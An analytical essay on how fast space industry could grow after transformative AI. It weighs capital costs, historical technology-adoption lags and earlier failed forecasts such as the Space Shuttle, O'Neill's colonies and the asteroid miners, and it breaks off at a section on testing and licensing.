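The AI boom is good evidence that investors can commit enormous amounts of capital quickly, but weaker evidence that they will wait years for a return. The owners of a data centre can rent out its computers to existing customers soon after it opens, and can judge demand before they build the next one. A lunar plant might have no customers or revenue for years. If their costs turn out to be low enough, orbital data centres would be easier to finance than a lunar plant, because they too could serve existing customers soon after opening.

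The AI boom also raises borrowing costs for everyone else. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, issued $121 billion in bonds in 2025 and were on course to issue far more in 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). The central banker Kevin Warsh described the competition for capital as real in the same article. The American government has had to offer higher yields as buyers turn to corporate bonds (Ma, 2026, *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*). By August, borrowing costs after inflation had reached their highest level in more than a decade across major economies (Robertson, 2026, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). AI is only part of the cause, because governments were also selling more bonds.

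The Next Web found that AI spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, with more cash going out than their businesses brought in. In 2026, a space company looking for investors willing to wait years for a return therefore has to compete with wealthy, well-known firms that also need cash.

### Whether fast growth would help or hurt

Transformative AI could make that competition much fiercer. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains the standard argument that people who expect to be much richer later value an extra dollar then less than a dollar today, so they save less readily and interest rates have to rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that fear of AI has the same effect, because people who doubt they will survive have little reason to save. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation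 Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that interest rates could rise even before the technology arrives, because households would already be competing for the wealth that will decide who controls the automated labour.

Higher rates would hurt long projects. But in a much richer world, a space company's customers would also have more to spend. The net effect depends on which grows faster, and a standard approximation shows how close the contest is:

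r ≈ δ + ηg

Here r is the interest rate, g is growth in consumption per person, δ is people's impatience, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Suppose δ is 1% and a space project will make a profit in year 20. The profit would be $1 billion if the economy stayed its present size, but it grows in line with consumption. The table gives the profit's value today, with growth of 2% and 11% a year.

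| η | Interest rate at 2% growth | Value today | Interest rate at 11% growth | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | $1.00 billion | 6.5% | $2.29 billion |
| 1 | 3% | $0.82 billion | 12% | $0.84 billion |
| 2 | 5% | $0.56 billion | 23% | $0.13 billion |

Faster growth more than doubles the project's value in the top row, barely changes it in the middle row and removes most of it in the bottom row. These results depend just as much on the assumption that profits keep pace with the economy. Profits could grow faster than that if Earth ran short of energy, or hardly at all if robots kept finding cheaper supplies on Earth. A growth forecast alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a boom would make a 20-year space project more or less attractive.

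In a full industrial explosion, Trammell and Korinek note, the interest rate must equal the return on machines. If robots on Earth doubled every year, $100 billion invested in them would grow, on paper, to about $105 quadrillion in 20 years, roughly 900 times the world's present yearly output. A lunar plant that earned nothing until year 20 could not compete with that return. But the robots would run short of sunlight after about twelve doublings, and the return on adding more of them on Earth would fall. On these assumptions, the cost of capital would delay private space industry for about as long as the boom on Earth lasted, which is a decade or so.

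Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a recent model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% even as the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, so risky ventures would pay much more to raise money.

A lunar plant is among the riskiest ventures. At a 20% required annual return, a private company would need $3.8 trillion in year 20 to justify its $100 billion investment, while a government that could borrow at close to zero would need little more than its money back. Taxpayers would bear the risk that private investors had refused, but a government might accept that to get the best sites on the Moon.

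## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Large-scale space industry means more than a trillion dollars of output a year, so a government that paid for the first lunar plant would still have most of the growth ahead of it. The best historical evidence on how long such growth takes comes from economists who have measured how earlier technologies spread. Their best-known result is an average adoption lag of 45 years.

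### What the 45-year average measures

The figure comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. In an earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), the average is 47 years and the median is 35, because some very slow cases pull the average up.

Comin and Hobijn did not look up adoption dates. They inferred them from how the use of each technology grew, with an equation that in simplified form is:

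log of use = fixed level + effect of income + steady trend + c × ln(t − T)

Here t is the current year, T is the year when adoption began, and c is a constant. The last term grows more slowly over time, by 20% of c per year five years after adoption and by 2% after fifty years. So if growth in a country's use is slowing sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. Comin and Hobijn date the invention of steam and motor ships to 1788, and estimate that adoption began in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

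The method is rough. In nearly a third of the 1,278 cases, it put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn discarded those results, but some of the estimates they kept are also odd, such as one implying that passenger railways reached the United States in about 1882, although the first ones opened around 1830.

A bigger problem for forecasting space industry is that the average gives every country equal weight, so it mostly reflects how long poorer countries took to get what richer ones already had. Space industry could reach 1% of world output even if only one country built it, so the lag in a leading country is a better guide. The table compares the average with the American lag, calculated from the gaps reported in the 2008 draft.

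| Technology | Invented | Average lag, years | American lag, years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 26 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

For these eight technologies, the average lag is about 49 years across countries and 21 in the United States. Comin and Hobijn also found that the lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. They admit that this trend can't continue forever. Extending it from the internet's eight-year lag would give a lag of zero for anything invented after about 2002.

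In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) applied a similar method to 31 technologies, some newer than those in earlier studies, in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. According to the paper's summary, lags fell from 50 years for inventions before 1950 to 15 years for those after 2000. But the only two technologies from after 2000 were 3G and 4G mobile networks, which had lags of seven and two years. The 15-year figure is closer to the average for all the technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17 years.

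Solar power took 56 years to spread, electric cars 37 and wind power 23. Part of the gap between these and mobile networks comes from the choice of starting dates. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973. But a lunar factory has more in common with a power plant than with a software upgrade, so the longer lags are probably the better guide to space industry.

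A technology can also arrive without being heavily used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates separately when each of 25 technologies reached a country and how intensively people there used it. Space industry has arguably arrived already but remains tiny. If the first commercial product made in orbit, the plastic beads of 1983, counts as the invention, the average 45-year lag ends in 2028, but few people expect large-scale space industry by then. An adoption lag is meaningful only if it is measured from the right invention, and nobody has yet invented a working lunar factory.

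### Why electric factories took forty years

A technology's benefits can come long after it arrives, as they did when factories electrified. Comin and Hobijn estimate that electricity reached the United States around 1902, but the big gains in manufacturing came after the First World War.

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet there was little sign in 1900 that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an article on History News Network. Owners had built each steam-powered factory around a single huge engine, which turned long shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, which all ran at the same speed. The factories had several floors to keep the machines close to the engine.

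The first factory owners to switch from steam to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Others gave each group of machines its own motor. According to the blog post *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, these changes brought almost no measurable gain because the factory's basic design stayed the same.

The gains from electric power came when manufacturers put a small motor in every machine, an arrangement known as unit drive. They could then take down the overhead shafts, which allowed lighter, single-story buildings, and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) dates the whole change to 1880 to 1930. Electric drive saved energy, but Devine considers the extra output from the same workers and equipment more important. *General Purpose Technologies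 and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) links the new factory design to a surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War.

Factory owners waited so long to electrify mainly because their old plants still worked. The economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, said the pace was slow because replacing serviceable plants was unprofitable. If a steam-powered mill was already paid for and had twenty good years left, replacing it with an electric one made sense only if the savings would cover the new mill's whole cost.

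The Moon has no old mills to write off, so this cause of delay would be absent there. But the design problem could well return. Just as the first electric factories copied steam-powered ones, the first lunar factories might copy factories on Earth, with furnaces that rely on Earth's gravity and machines that shed heat into the air. Capable AI could compare thousands of layouts before anyone built one, so this stage should take much less than forty years. The AI would still need measurements from machines on the Moon to determine which simulations were accurate.

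### Generative AI has spread widely but not deeply

Generative AI is the latest major technology to spread, and the first that can help its users learn it. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found from national surveys that Americans adopted generative AI at work faster than they had adopted the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product.

How far AI has spread depends on what a survey counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI. These figures are compatible because most firms are tiny, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees employ 56% of workers.

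The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI kept rising, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was about 41%, as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a much higher share, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September. The sources probably count different businesses, since the gap is too large to come from timing. Worldwide, 17.8% of working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

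The share of work that AI helps with is much smaller. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that American workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours by the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. The workers estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours. On these figures, use is growing by about 28% a year, and at that rate it would reach half of all working hours in a little over eight years.

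*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. This looks a lot like the delay with electricity in 1900, but it's also what one would expect if the earlier AI models weren't good enough to change much. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

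Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that generative AI was used least in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Chatbots spread fast because customers already had computers, phones and internet connections. Robots have to be manufactured, delivered and repaired, so the speed of chatbot adoption is weak evidence of how fast robots will spread, on Earth or in space.

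### Cases that moved fast

Heavy industry can grow quickly too. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled once a year on average, the pace Davidson and Hadshar expect from the first robots, but it grew much faster than that at first and by only about 12% in 1944. Shipbuilders sped up just as much. The first Liberty ship, a standard wartime freighter, took about eight months to build in 1941. By 1943, the average was about six weeks.

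During the Second World War, the US government avoided the usual delay by removing manufacturers' financial risk. It promised to buy everything they made, paid for many of the factories, and stopped the production of civilian cars to free carmakers' workers and materials. Most of the aircraft came from designs that engineers had begun before America entered the war, and the Liberty ship used an old-fashioned steam engine because many firms could make it. Even so, Ford's giant Willow Run plant took about three years from the start of construction to reach a rate of one bomber an hour. Some of the hurriedly built ships had welded hulls that cracked in cold water, and a few broke in two.

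The expansion of Chinese solar manufacturing took longer and had less central direction. China made very few solar panels in 2000, but about four fifths of the world's supply by the early 2020s. German subsidies created much of the early demand by guaranteeing a price for solar power for twenty years. Chinese companies could buy complete production lines from foreign equipment makers, and local governments helped them get land and credit. Panels are also small and identical, so a manufacturer could try an improvement one month and sell the result the next, whereas the builder of a nuclear reactor might wait ten years to use what it had learned.

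Smartphones spread quickly without needing a government programme. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and by 2013 more than half of American adults owned a smartphone. Mobile networks already existed, people were used to replacing their phones every few years, phone companies spread the price over monthly bills, and each buyer could decide alone. The lags that Fink and colleagues found for mobile networks fit this explanation, since companies could put much of the equipment for a new generation on the masts they had built for the last one. But those lags are based on how many people lived within reach of a network, and extending coverage is easier than getting people to use the network.

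In all of these cases, the fast growth came long after the technology was invented. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, Bell Labs made its solar cell in 1954, and mobile phones were more than thirty years old when the iPhone appeared. Off-world industry has no mature product to mass-produce. If AI designed one, however, a government could copy the wartime method almost exactly by choosing a workable design early, ordering thousands and accepting that some would fail.

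### The energy pattern

Adoption lags describe when a technology arrives, but how fast it grows after that is closer to the question about space. *No Quick Switch to Low-Carbon Energy* (2009), by Kramer and Haigh, who worked for the oil company Shell, examines the past growth of energy sources such as oil, natural gas and nuclear power. New sources grew about tenfold a decade, or 26% a year, until they supplied around 1% of the world's energy. Growth then slowed as each source approached its eventual share of the market.

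Several things may limit how quickly a new energy source spreads. Early on, companies have to build and run one round of plants before anyone will order a larger one, and they need time to train workers and find suppliers. Later, the new source has to replace equipment that still works. If power stations last 25 to 50 years, their owners replace only 2% to 4% of them in a typical year.

Solar power has since grown faster than this pattern. Its electricity output rose roughly thirtyfold between 2000 and 2010, from about 1 terawatt-hour to more than 30, and about 25-fold over the next decade, to about 850. Solar passed 1% of the world's energy around 2020 but still grew by about 25% a year over the next four years. Nuclear power expanded quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, but has produced roughly the same amount of electricity since the early 2000s. Tenfold growth per decade is therefore a reasonable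 middle estimate, though faster growth is possible. Mass-produced satellites might spread more like solar panels, and lunar smelters more like nuclear plants.

The pattern also leaves out the wait before growth begins. According to an article on Resilience, a study of energy technologies found that at least 30 to 40 years pass between discovery and significant deployment. Solar power in Germany took 55 years by the study's count, from the 1954 solar cell to 2009, when the country reached a fifth of its 2015 capacity.

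### Off-world industry at the same pace

An industry that grows tenfold a decade is 1,000 times larger after 30 years. From the earlier starting point of $1 billion a year, off-world industry would need somewhat longer than that to reach 1% of world output, because the world economy will also grow. The table applies three historical growth rates and assumes the world economy grows 3% a year. All the results are inferred estimates.

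| Pace | Average yearly growth | Years to 1% of world output, from $1 billion | From $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy sources, tenfold a decade | 26% | 35 | 47 |
| Solar power, 2000–2020 | 40% | 23 | 30 |
| American military aircraft, 1940–1944 | 100% | 11 | 14 |

The spread of earlier energy technologies suggests that space industry would take decades rather than centuries to reach a large scale once growth begins. Even if engineers needed another 20 years to build the first off-world plant worth copying, the total would be 55 to 67 years. On this pattern, expansion would take centuries only if growth never properly started or stalled early.

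The aircraft row is the least reliable, because the boom multiplied output only 16-fold and ended when the buyer no longer needed more. Space industry would have to keep up that pace for more than a decade. Starlink has also grown much faster than 26% a year, but its satellites come from factories on Earth, so its growth doesn't establish how fast industry in space could expand.

Space industry could stall early, as airships, supersonic airliners and wave power did. The historical data leave out such cases because Comin and Hobijn chose major technologies, and Kramer and Haigh's pattern describes energy sources that became large. The 35-year figure therefore estimates how long success would take, not how likely it is. The lack of customers for space goods is a good reason to think success is far from certain.

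### How well the comparison holds

Human workers and managers adopted all these technologies. Fink and colleagues write that what usually slows them down is having to learn new skills, reorganise businesses and build the infrastructure a technology needs. Transformative AI would remove most of the delay from learning skills and much of the delay from reorganising, at least inside a company that let AI run it. Kapoor and Narayanan's speed limits would still apply wherever the company needed permission or customers.

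AI might also shorten the lags because it would do research quickly. Drivers in 1973 had no good electric car to buy. Batteries were heavy, expensive and short-lived, and engineers spent decades improving them. Research and development took up much of the 37-year lag for electric cars and much of the 56-year lag for solar power. Adoption studies can't separate time spent improving a product from time spent persuading people to use it. Applying historical lags unchanged to the period after transformative AI arrives therefore probably overstates the delay.

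The lack of local infrastructure, by contrast, would tend to slow the spread of space industry. Every technology in these studies arrived in places that already had workers, roads, repair shops, air and water. Wartime aircraft plants drew on the world's largest car industry, and solar farms connected to existing power grids. An off-world plant would have none of this, and the historical averages include no comparable case.

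Offshore oil may be the closest precedent for space industry. In 1947 a company drilled the first productive well out of sight of land, in the Gulf of Mexico, and offshore fields now supply more than a quarter of the world's oil. The companies had to bring their own power, housing and supplies out to sea, and they managed it within a few decades. But shipyards on land built the platforms, boats could bring a replacement for a broken pump, and the oil sold into a market that was already enormous.

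Offshore oil companies have always built their platforms on land. Space companies might likewise find it cheaper for a long time to build everything on Earth and launch it, in which case off-world production would grow more slowly than activity in space. A lunar industry that made its own machines would first have to reproduce a long chain of suppliers. AI could plan that chain in advance, but robots would still have to build each part of it.

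## How earlier forecasts of space industry turned out

Since the 1970s, engineers and investors have published dates and budgets for space colonies, mines and orbital factories. Many of those dates have passed, and none of the projects exists on anything like the promised scale. The plans failed because of different problems, and capable AI would help much more with some of these than with others.

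### Fifty flights a year

Most forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that NASA's Space Shuttle would make it cheap to reach orbit. In 1970 Max Hunter of the aircraft company Lockheed proposed 95 flights a year at about $350,000 each, according to the history *The Space Shuttle Decision*. NASA's promises were more modest by 1972, when its leaders told the White House that they could develop the Shuttle for $5.15 billion and fly it for $7.7 million a mission. They justified the investment on the basis of 50 missions a year.

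In 1985, its busiest year, the Shuttle flew nine times. NASA had planned to prepare each returning craft for its next flight in 10 working days, but preparation took 67 days on average. A mission cost more than $140 million, seven times the promised figure after adjusting for inflation. These numbers come from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the Shuttle's second fatal accident.

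The gap later widened. Pielke (2011), in *Space Shuttle Costs*, put the average cost of a flight between 1982 and 2010 at $1.2 billion in 2010 dollars, or $1.5 billion with development included. NASA had promised about $33 million in the same dollars. Much of the difference came from the low flight rate, because NASA had to pay for staff and facilities however often the Shuttle flew. From 1991 to 2010 it spent about $4.7 billion a year on an average of 4.7 flights. Even with 50 flights a year on that budget, each would have cost $94 million, nearly three times what NASA had promised.

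Some of the Space Shuttle's problems came from its design. The White House budget office capped development spending, so NASA dropped its plan for a fully reusable vehicle and chose boosters that were cheaper to develop but more expensive to operate. The shuttle also needed large wings and a tougher heat shield to meet the military's requirements. The programme ended up needing 35,000 people to service and maintain the vehicles, according to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011).

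Forecasts based on the Shuttle's flight record were much more accurate than those based on its plans, though still a little too optimistic. With eight years of data, Pielke and his colleague Radford Byerly, both sceptics, projected eight flights a year from 1991 at about $800 million each. The actual figures were 4.7 flights a year and $1 billion each.

### Colonies and power stations

Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, wanted to use cheap launches to build cities in space. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), he gave 1988 as the earliest date for a colony of 10,000 people and 2008 for one that could hold up to 20 million. The first colony would weigh 500,000 tonnes, with 98% of the material from the Moon, and would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme.

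The colonists would pay their way by building satellites that beamed solar power to Earth. Under a plan in the U.S. Congress' *SPS Hearings, 94th Congress January 1976*, the first colony would take six years to build, and colonies would then copy themselves every two years. By year 13, their satellites could meet America's electricity needs. Others were already much less hopeful about the cost. PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976) reported estimates of $33 billion to $260 billion for the first colony, with the highest coming from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

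O'Neill's budget depended on a heavy rocket derived from the Shuttle, which he expected to launch cargo to low orbit for about $940 a kilogram in late-2000s dollars. The Space Review's *Revisiting Island One* redid his calculation at $22,000 a kilogram, which seemed about the best price achievable at the time, and the launch cost rose from $60–450 billion to $1.5–10 trillion. O'Neill had also expected 10 to 20 rockets to make 3,000 flights in six years. At the rate each Shuttle actually flew, that many flights would have needed 150 to 200 rockets.

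Launch prices have since fallen to about $2,000 a kilogram, only around twice what O'Neill assumed, but nobody is building his colony. Its planned product, solar power from orbit, was also a problem. Over a year, a solar panel in orbit receives roughly four times as much sunlight as one in a sunny desert, but O'Neill expected to lose about half of the power in sending it to Earth. The remaining twofold advantage had to cover the cost of the whole project, and the price of solar panels on the ground has since fallen by much more than a factor of two.

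The American government studied solar power satellites without the colonies. From 1977 the energy department and NASA spent $15.6 million on designs for a fleet of 60, each weighing 50,000 tonnes and supplying five gigawatts. They expected to add two a year from 2000 (*Electricity from Space*, 2016). Each satellite would have needed about 200 launches of a rocket that could lift 420 tonnes, more than five times the heaviest American payload of the time. Nearly 1,000 people would have had to live in space to build and run the fleet.

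Political support for the satellites ran out before anyone could test the idea. Interest had risen after the 1973 oil embargo, but the Reagan administration preferred conventional energy. According to L5 News' *Press Misinterprets NRC Report on SPS*, the energy department asked for no more money, and a critique by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, led to a newspaper headline about a $3 trillion cost. Congress's technology office had been generally favourable. The satellites might well have failed on cost anyway.

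### Medicines and crystals from orbit

By 1984, forecasters had turned their attention to goods. In *Enterprise in Orbit*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Copulos (1984) repeated an estimate that seven space products and services would add $65.3 billion to American output by 2000. He also thought permanent colonies would almost surely exist by the end of the 1990s. In *Government Obstacles to the Commercial Use of Space*, Copulos (1985) expected goods made in space to sell for more than $65 billion a year by 2001, and space enterprises to add between $500 billion and $1 trillion to American output by 2010. His model had almost no way to predict a failure because it drew on the growth of cars, aviation, computers and nuclear power, which all became large industries.

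The world's space economy reached $686 billion in 2025, which is within the range Copulos predicted America's alone would reach in 2010. But hardly any of it came from goods made in space, the most specific part of his forecast.

The most promising project of the 1980s came from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas and the drug company Ortho. *Medicines from Space* (Ackerman 1995) describes their plan to purify erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Their machine separated biological materials with an electric field, which works better without gravity because heavy particles do not sink and warm fluid does not rise. Pink Sheet's *Next in space* reports that McDonnell Douglas predicted an uncrewed drug factory could be in orbit in 1989.

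Ortho pulled out, and NASA grounded the Shuttle after the Challenger accident in January 1986. McDonnell Douglas wrote off $12.1 million that year. In 1989, when the orbital factory might have launched, American regulators approved erythropoietin made by genetically engineered cells, which companies could grow in ordinary factories on Earth. The accident stopped the project, but this better method would probably have made it pointless within a few years.

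In a 1988 Los Angeles Times article, *Private Investment in Space May Be Pie-in-the-Sky Goal*, an investment banker said he knew of no space venture whose revenue could cover its full cost. Experts told the newspaper that a large, profitable space sector was decades away, and they were right about manufacturing.

Getting to orbit and back is now much easier, but Varda, which brings capsules home several times a year, still has no space-made drug on sale. When NASA announced a new plan called Ignition in March 2026, it acknowledged that commercial markets in low orbit had not materialised, according to *A Skeptical Analysis of the Space Economy Outlook 2026*, an article on the trade site New Space Economy.

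### The asteroid miners

Planetary Resources announced its plans in 2012 with backing from several technology billionaires, and its founders spoke of having a fuel depot in space by 2020, supplied with water from asteroids. Deep Space Industries followed in 2013 and hoped to send its first prospecting craft in 2015. Planetary Resources got as far as testing two small satellites in Earth orbit. It ran short of money in 2018, and a blockchain company bought it. Deep Space Industries turned to making thrusters for other people's satellites before a new owner bought it in early 2019.

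Both companies failed to persuade investors to pay for a decade of work with no customers at the end of it. Neither reached an asteroid, so their failure provides no evidence about whether mining one would work. A newer company, AstroForge, sent a small probe towards an asteroid in February 2025 and lost contact with it soon after launch.

Forecasts for the whole space economy have missed by less. In 2020 Bank of America predicted that it would grow from about $423 billion to $1.4 trillion by 2030. At a constant growth rate, that implies about $770 billion for 2025. The consultancy Novaspace's figure for that year, $626 billion, is 19% short, and the Space Foundation's, $686 billion, is 11% short. New Space Economy compares Novaspace's figure with $912 billion, which exaggerates the miss because it assumes the same dollar increase every year. Forecasts of which space businesses would grow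 were further off than forecasts of the total. Many forecasters of the early 2020s expected tourism to matter by now, but Virgin Galactic's revenue in 2025 was $2 million.

### Twelve tonnes on the Moon

Four NASA scientists and engineers produced the most detailed plan for a space industry that builds itself. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016, first published in 2013), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues calculated that landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years could start an industry that needed nothing more from Earth.

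The first set of machines would weigh 7.7 tonnes and include excavators, chemical plants, a metals refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled by people on Earth. These machines could not copy themselves, but would make a cruder generation from poor alloys, weighing 2.5 times as much for the same work. Each later generation would make better materials and more of its own electronics, while the parts it could not yet make on the Moon would come from Earth. The sixth generation would make everything, including computer chips.

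In the slow version, 12 tonnes sent from Earth grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. In the fast version, the factories run at full speed, and 41 tonnes from Earth grow into up to 40,000 tonnes with up to 100,000 robots.

Growth then does the rest. The fifth generation in the model uses about 10¹⁵ joules of energy a year, and the United States uses about 10²⁰. Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry triples every year, so it overtakes the United States after 11 years:

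10¹⁵ × 3¹¹ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰

After 12 more years, the industry would be about a million times larger than the American economy. This result depends heavily on the industry tripling each year. Overtaking American energy use would take 17 years if the industry only doubled each year, and 50 years if it grew tenfold each decade, as successful energy sources on Earth have.

Several of the earlier assumptions matter almost as much:

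- **Printing speed.** The main cases assume that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour. Commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15, at which rate one generation could take ten years to build the next. Six generations could then take up to 60 years. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting many of the parts in moulds instead.
- **Sunlight.** The machines run 70% of the time, which is possible only on high ground near the poles. Cutting this to 40% shrinks the final industry more than tenfold.
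- **Robot skill.** If assembly takes three times as long, Earth must send 83 tonnes, or the programme must last another six to eight years.
- **Computer chips.** If the Moon never makes its own, the mass that Earth has to send grows exponentially along with the industry.

The model also leaves out the cost of developing the machines and controlling them from Earth, which is probably most of the total. Landing 12 tonnes requires launching about 48 tonnes to low orbit, which would cost less than $100 million at $2,000 a kilogram. But Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, calculated a cost of $17 billion to $60 billion by pricing the hardware at the same rate per tonne as the International Space Station. He expected the true figure to be far lower, because robotic hardware does not have to be safe for astronauts.

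Metzger warned that without a crewed base nearby, the model might prove "far too simplistic", since machines would break and nobody would be there to fix them. The original study relied on a forecast that robots would learn about as well as mice by 2030, and on a growing staff of human operators until then. Transformative AI would help a great deal, because robots that could diagnose and repair one another would replace both the operators and the crew. But the machines would still have limited hours of sunlight and need wear tests on the Moon.

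By 2016 nobody had funded the larger study that Metzger and colleagues had hoped to prompt. Since then, space agencies and companies have tested a few of the technologies that space industry would need. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made about 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian air between 2021 and 2023. In March 2025, Firefly's Blue Ghost lander collected soil on the Moon with jets of gas and cleared dust from surfaces with electric fields. A NASA drill for finding ice reached the Moon the same month, but its lander fell over, so the drill never entered the ground. NASA cancelled an ice-hunting rover in 2024 and revived it a year later. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil in a laboratory on Earth.

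By the end of 2025, no machine on the Moon had made metal, solar cells or spare parts from lunar soil. The plan's 20-year period has therefore not started, and its forecast has not been tested.

### Falcon 9 and Starlink

Pessimists have also been wrong, most clearly about launch. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board doubted that launching spacecraft would become as routine as air travel in any reader's lifetime. In July 2011, Physics Today called cheap access to space a distant dream. The Space Review gave $22,000 a kilogram as a reasonable best case for the price of launch, which is about eleven times today's price.

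SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and flew a used one in 2017. In 2025 it launched the rocket about 165 times, more than the Shuttle flew in 30 years. The Columbia board's sentence is still literally true, since 165 flights a year is nothing like air travel, but anyone who took it as a reason not to expect cheap launches made a serious mistake.

Early large satellite constellations had an equally poor record. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 and Globalstar in 2002. Teledesic, which had planned hundreds of satellites for internet access, also stopped work in 2002. But Starlink had more than 9,000 working satellites by the end of 2025 and took in $11.4 billion that year, according to New Space Economy.

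Starlink's success has been hard to copy. Amazon had about 241 satellites in orbit by mid-April 2026, but its licence required 1,618 by the end of July, and it asked regulators for two more years. SpaceX had the advantage of its own rocket, and Starlink created demand for that rocket's launches. Defenders of lunar industry hope that fuel production and factories on the Moon will support each other in roughly the same way. But Starlink also had paying customers on Earth almost from the start.

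Even this success took a long time. SpaceX was founded in 2002, first landed a booster in 2015 and first flew more than 100 times in a year in 2024. AI could shorten that considerably, since much of the time went into design and learning from failures. But SpaceX was improving on existing rockets, and there is no existing lunar factory to improve on.

### Which causes AI would remove

The table sets out what went wrong with each forecast. The last column is a judgement, since none of the forecasters considered transformative AI.

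| Forecast | Date promised | Outcome | Main causes | What capable AI might change (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 Shuttle flights a year | 1980s | Never more than nine | Compromised design, slow repairs | A lot: better designs and much cheaper repairs |
| First colony of 10,000 people | 1988 | Never funded | Launch price, weak product, no political support | Cheaper construction, but also cheaper power on Earth |
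| 60 solar power satellites | 2000–2030 | None built | Lost political support, launch price | Cheaper construction, but not the politics |
| $65 billion a year of goods made in space | 2001 | Almost none | Shuttle accident, better methods on Earth | Little: methods on Earth would improve too |
| Fuel depot supplied by asteroids | 2020 | Companies sold | No customers, impatient investors | Cheaper missions, but not more customers |
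| Self-expanding lunar factory | About 20 years from the start | Not started | No funding, untested machines | A lot: robots could run and repair it |

Salaries made up $7.8 billion of O'Neill's $30.7 billion budget, and moving people and cargo made up $17.3 billion. Free labour would therefore have directly saved only about a quarter of the budget. But rockets are expensive partly because of the wages of the people who build and service them, so an AI that cut those wages too might have saved most of the total. Even then, O'Neill's electricity would have had to compete with cheaper power on the ground.

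These failures are not independent. O'Neill's colonies and the drug factories both relied on the Shuttle or a rocket derived from it, so one bad forecast about launch made several others wrong. The sample is also small and hand-picked, because people remember grand plans that failed better than dull forecasts that came true. It is no basis for a rule such as "multiply the optimist's date by three", since most of the projects have never happened and so have no actual date to compare with the forecast.

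Many of the forecasts were also conditional. O'Neill gave the earliest dates possible if work began soon, and Metzger and colleagues described what would follow if somebody paid for the first machines. Nobody funded either plan, so neither schedule was properly tested. A prediction that robots could build a lunar industry within ten years of transformative AI also depends on someone paying to start the work, and O'Neill's plan has gone without that funding for more than fifty years.

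## How long testing and licensing take

Even a well-funded space programme would have to build machines, fly them and wait to see what broke. It would also need permission from at least one government. Capable AI could finish a design or fill in an application almost at once, but it could do much less to shorten a two-year flight to an asteroid. Recent projects give some idea of how long each kind of work takes.

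### NASA's long schedules

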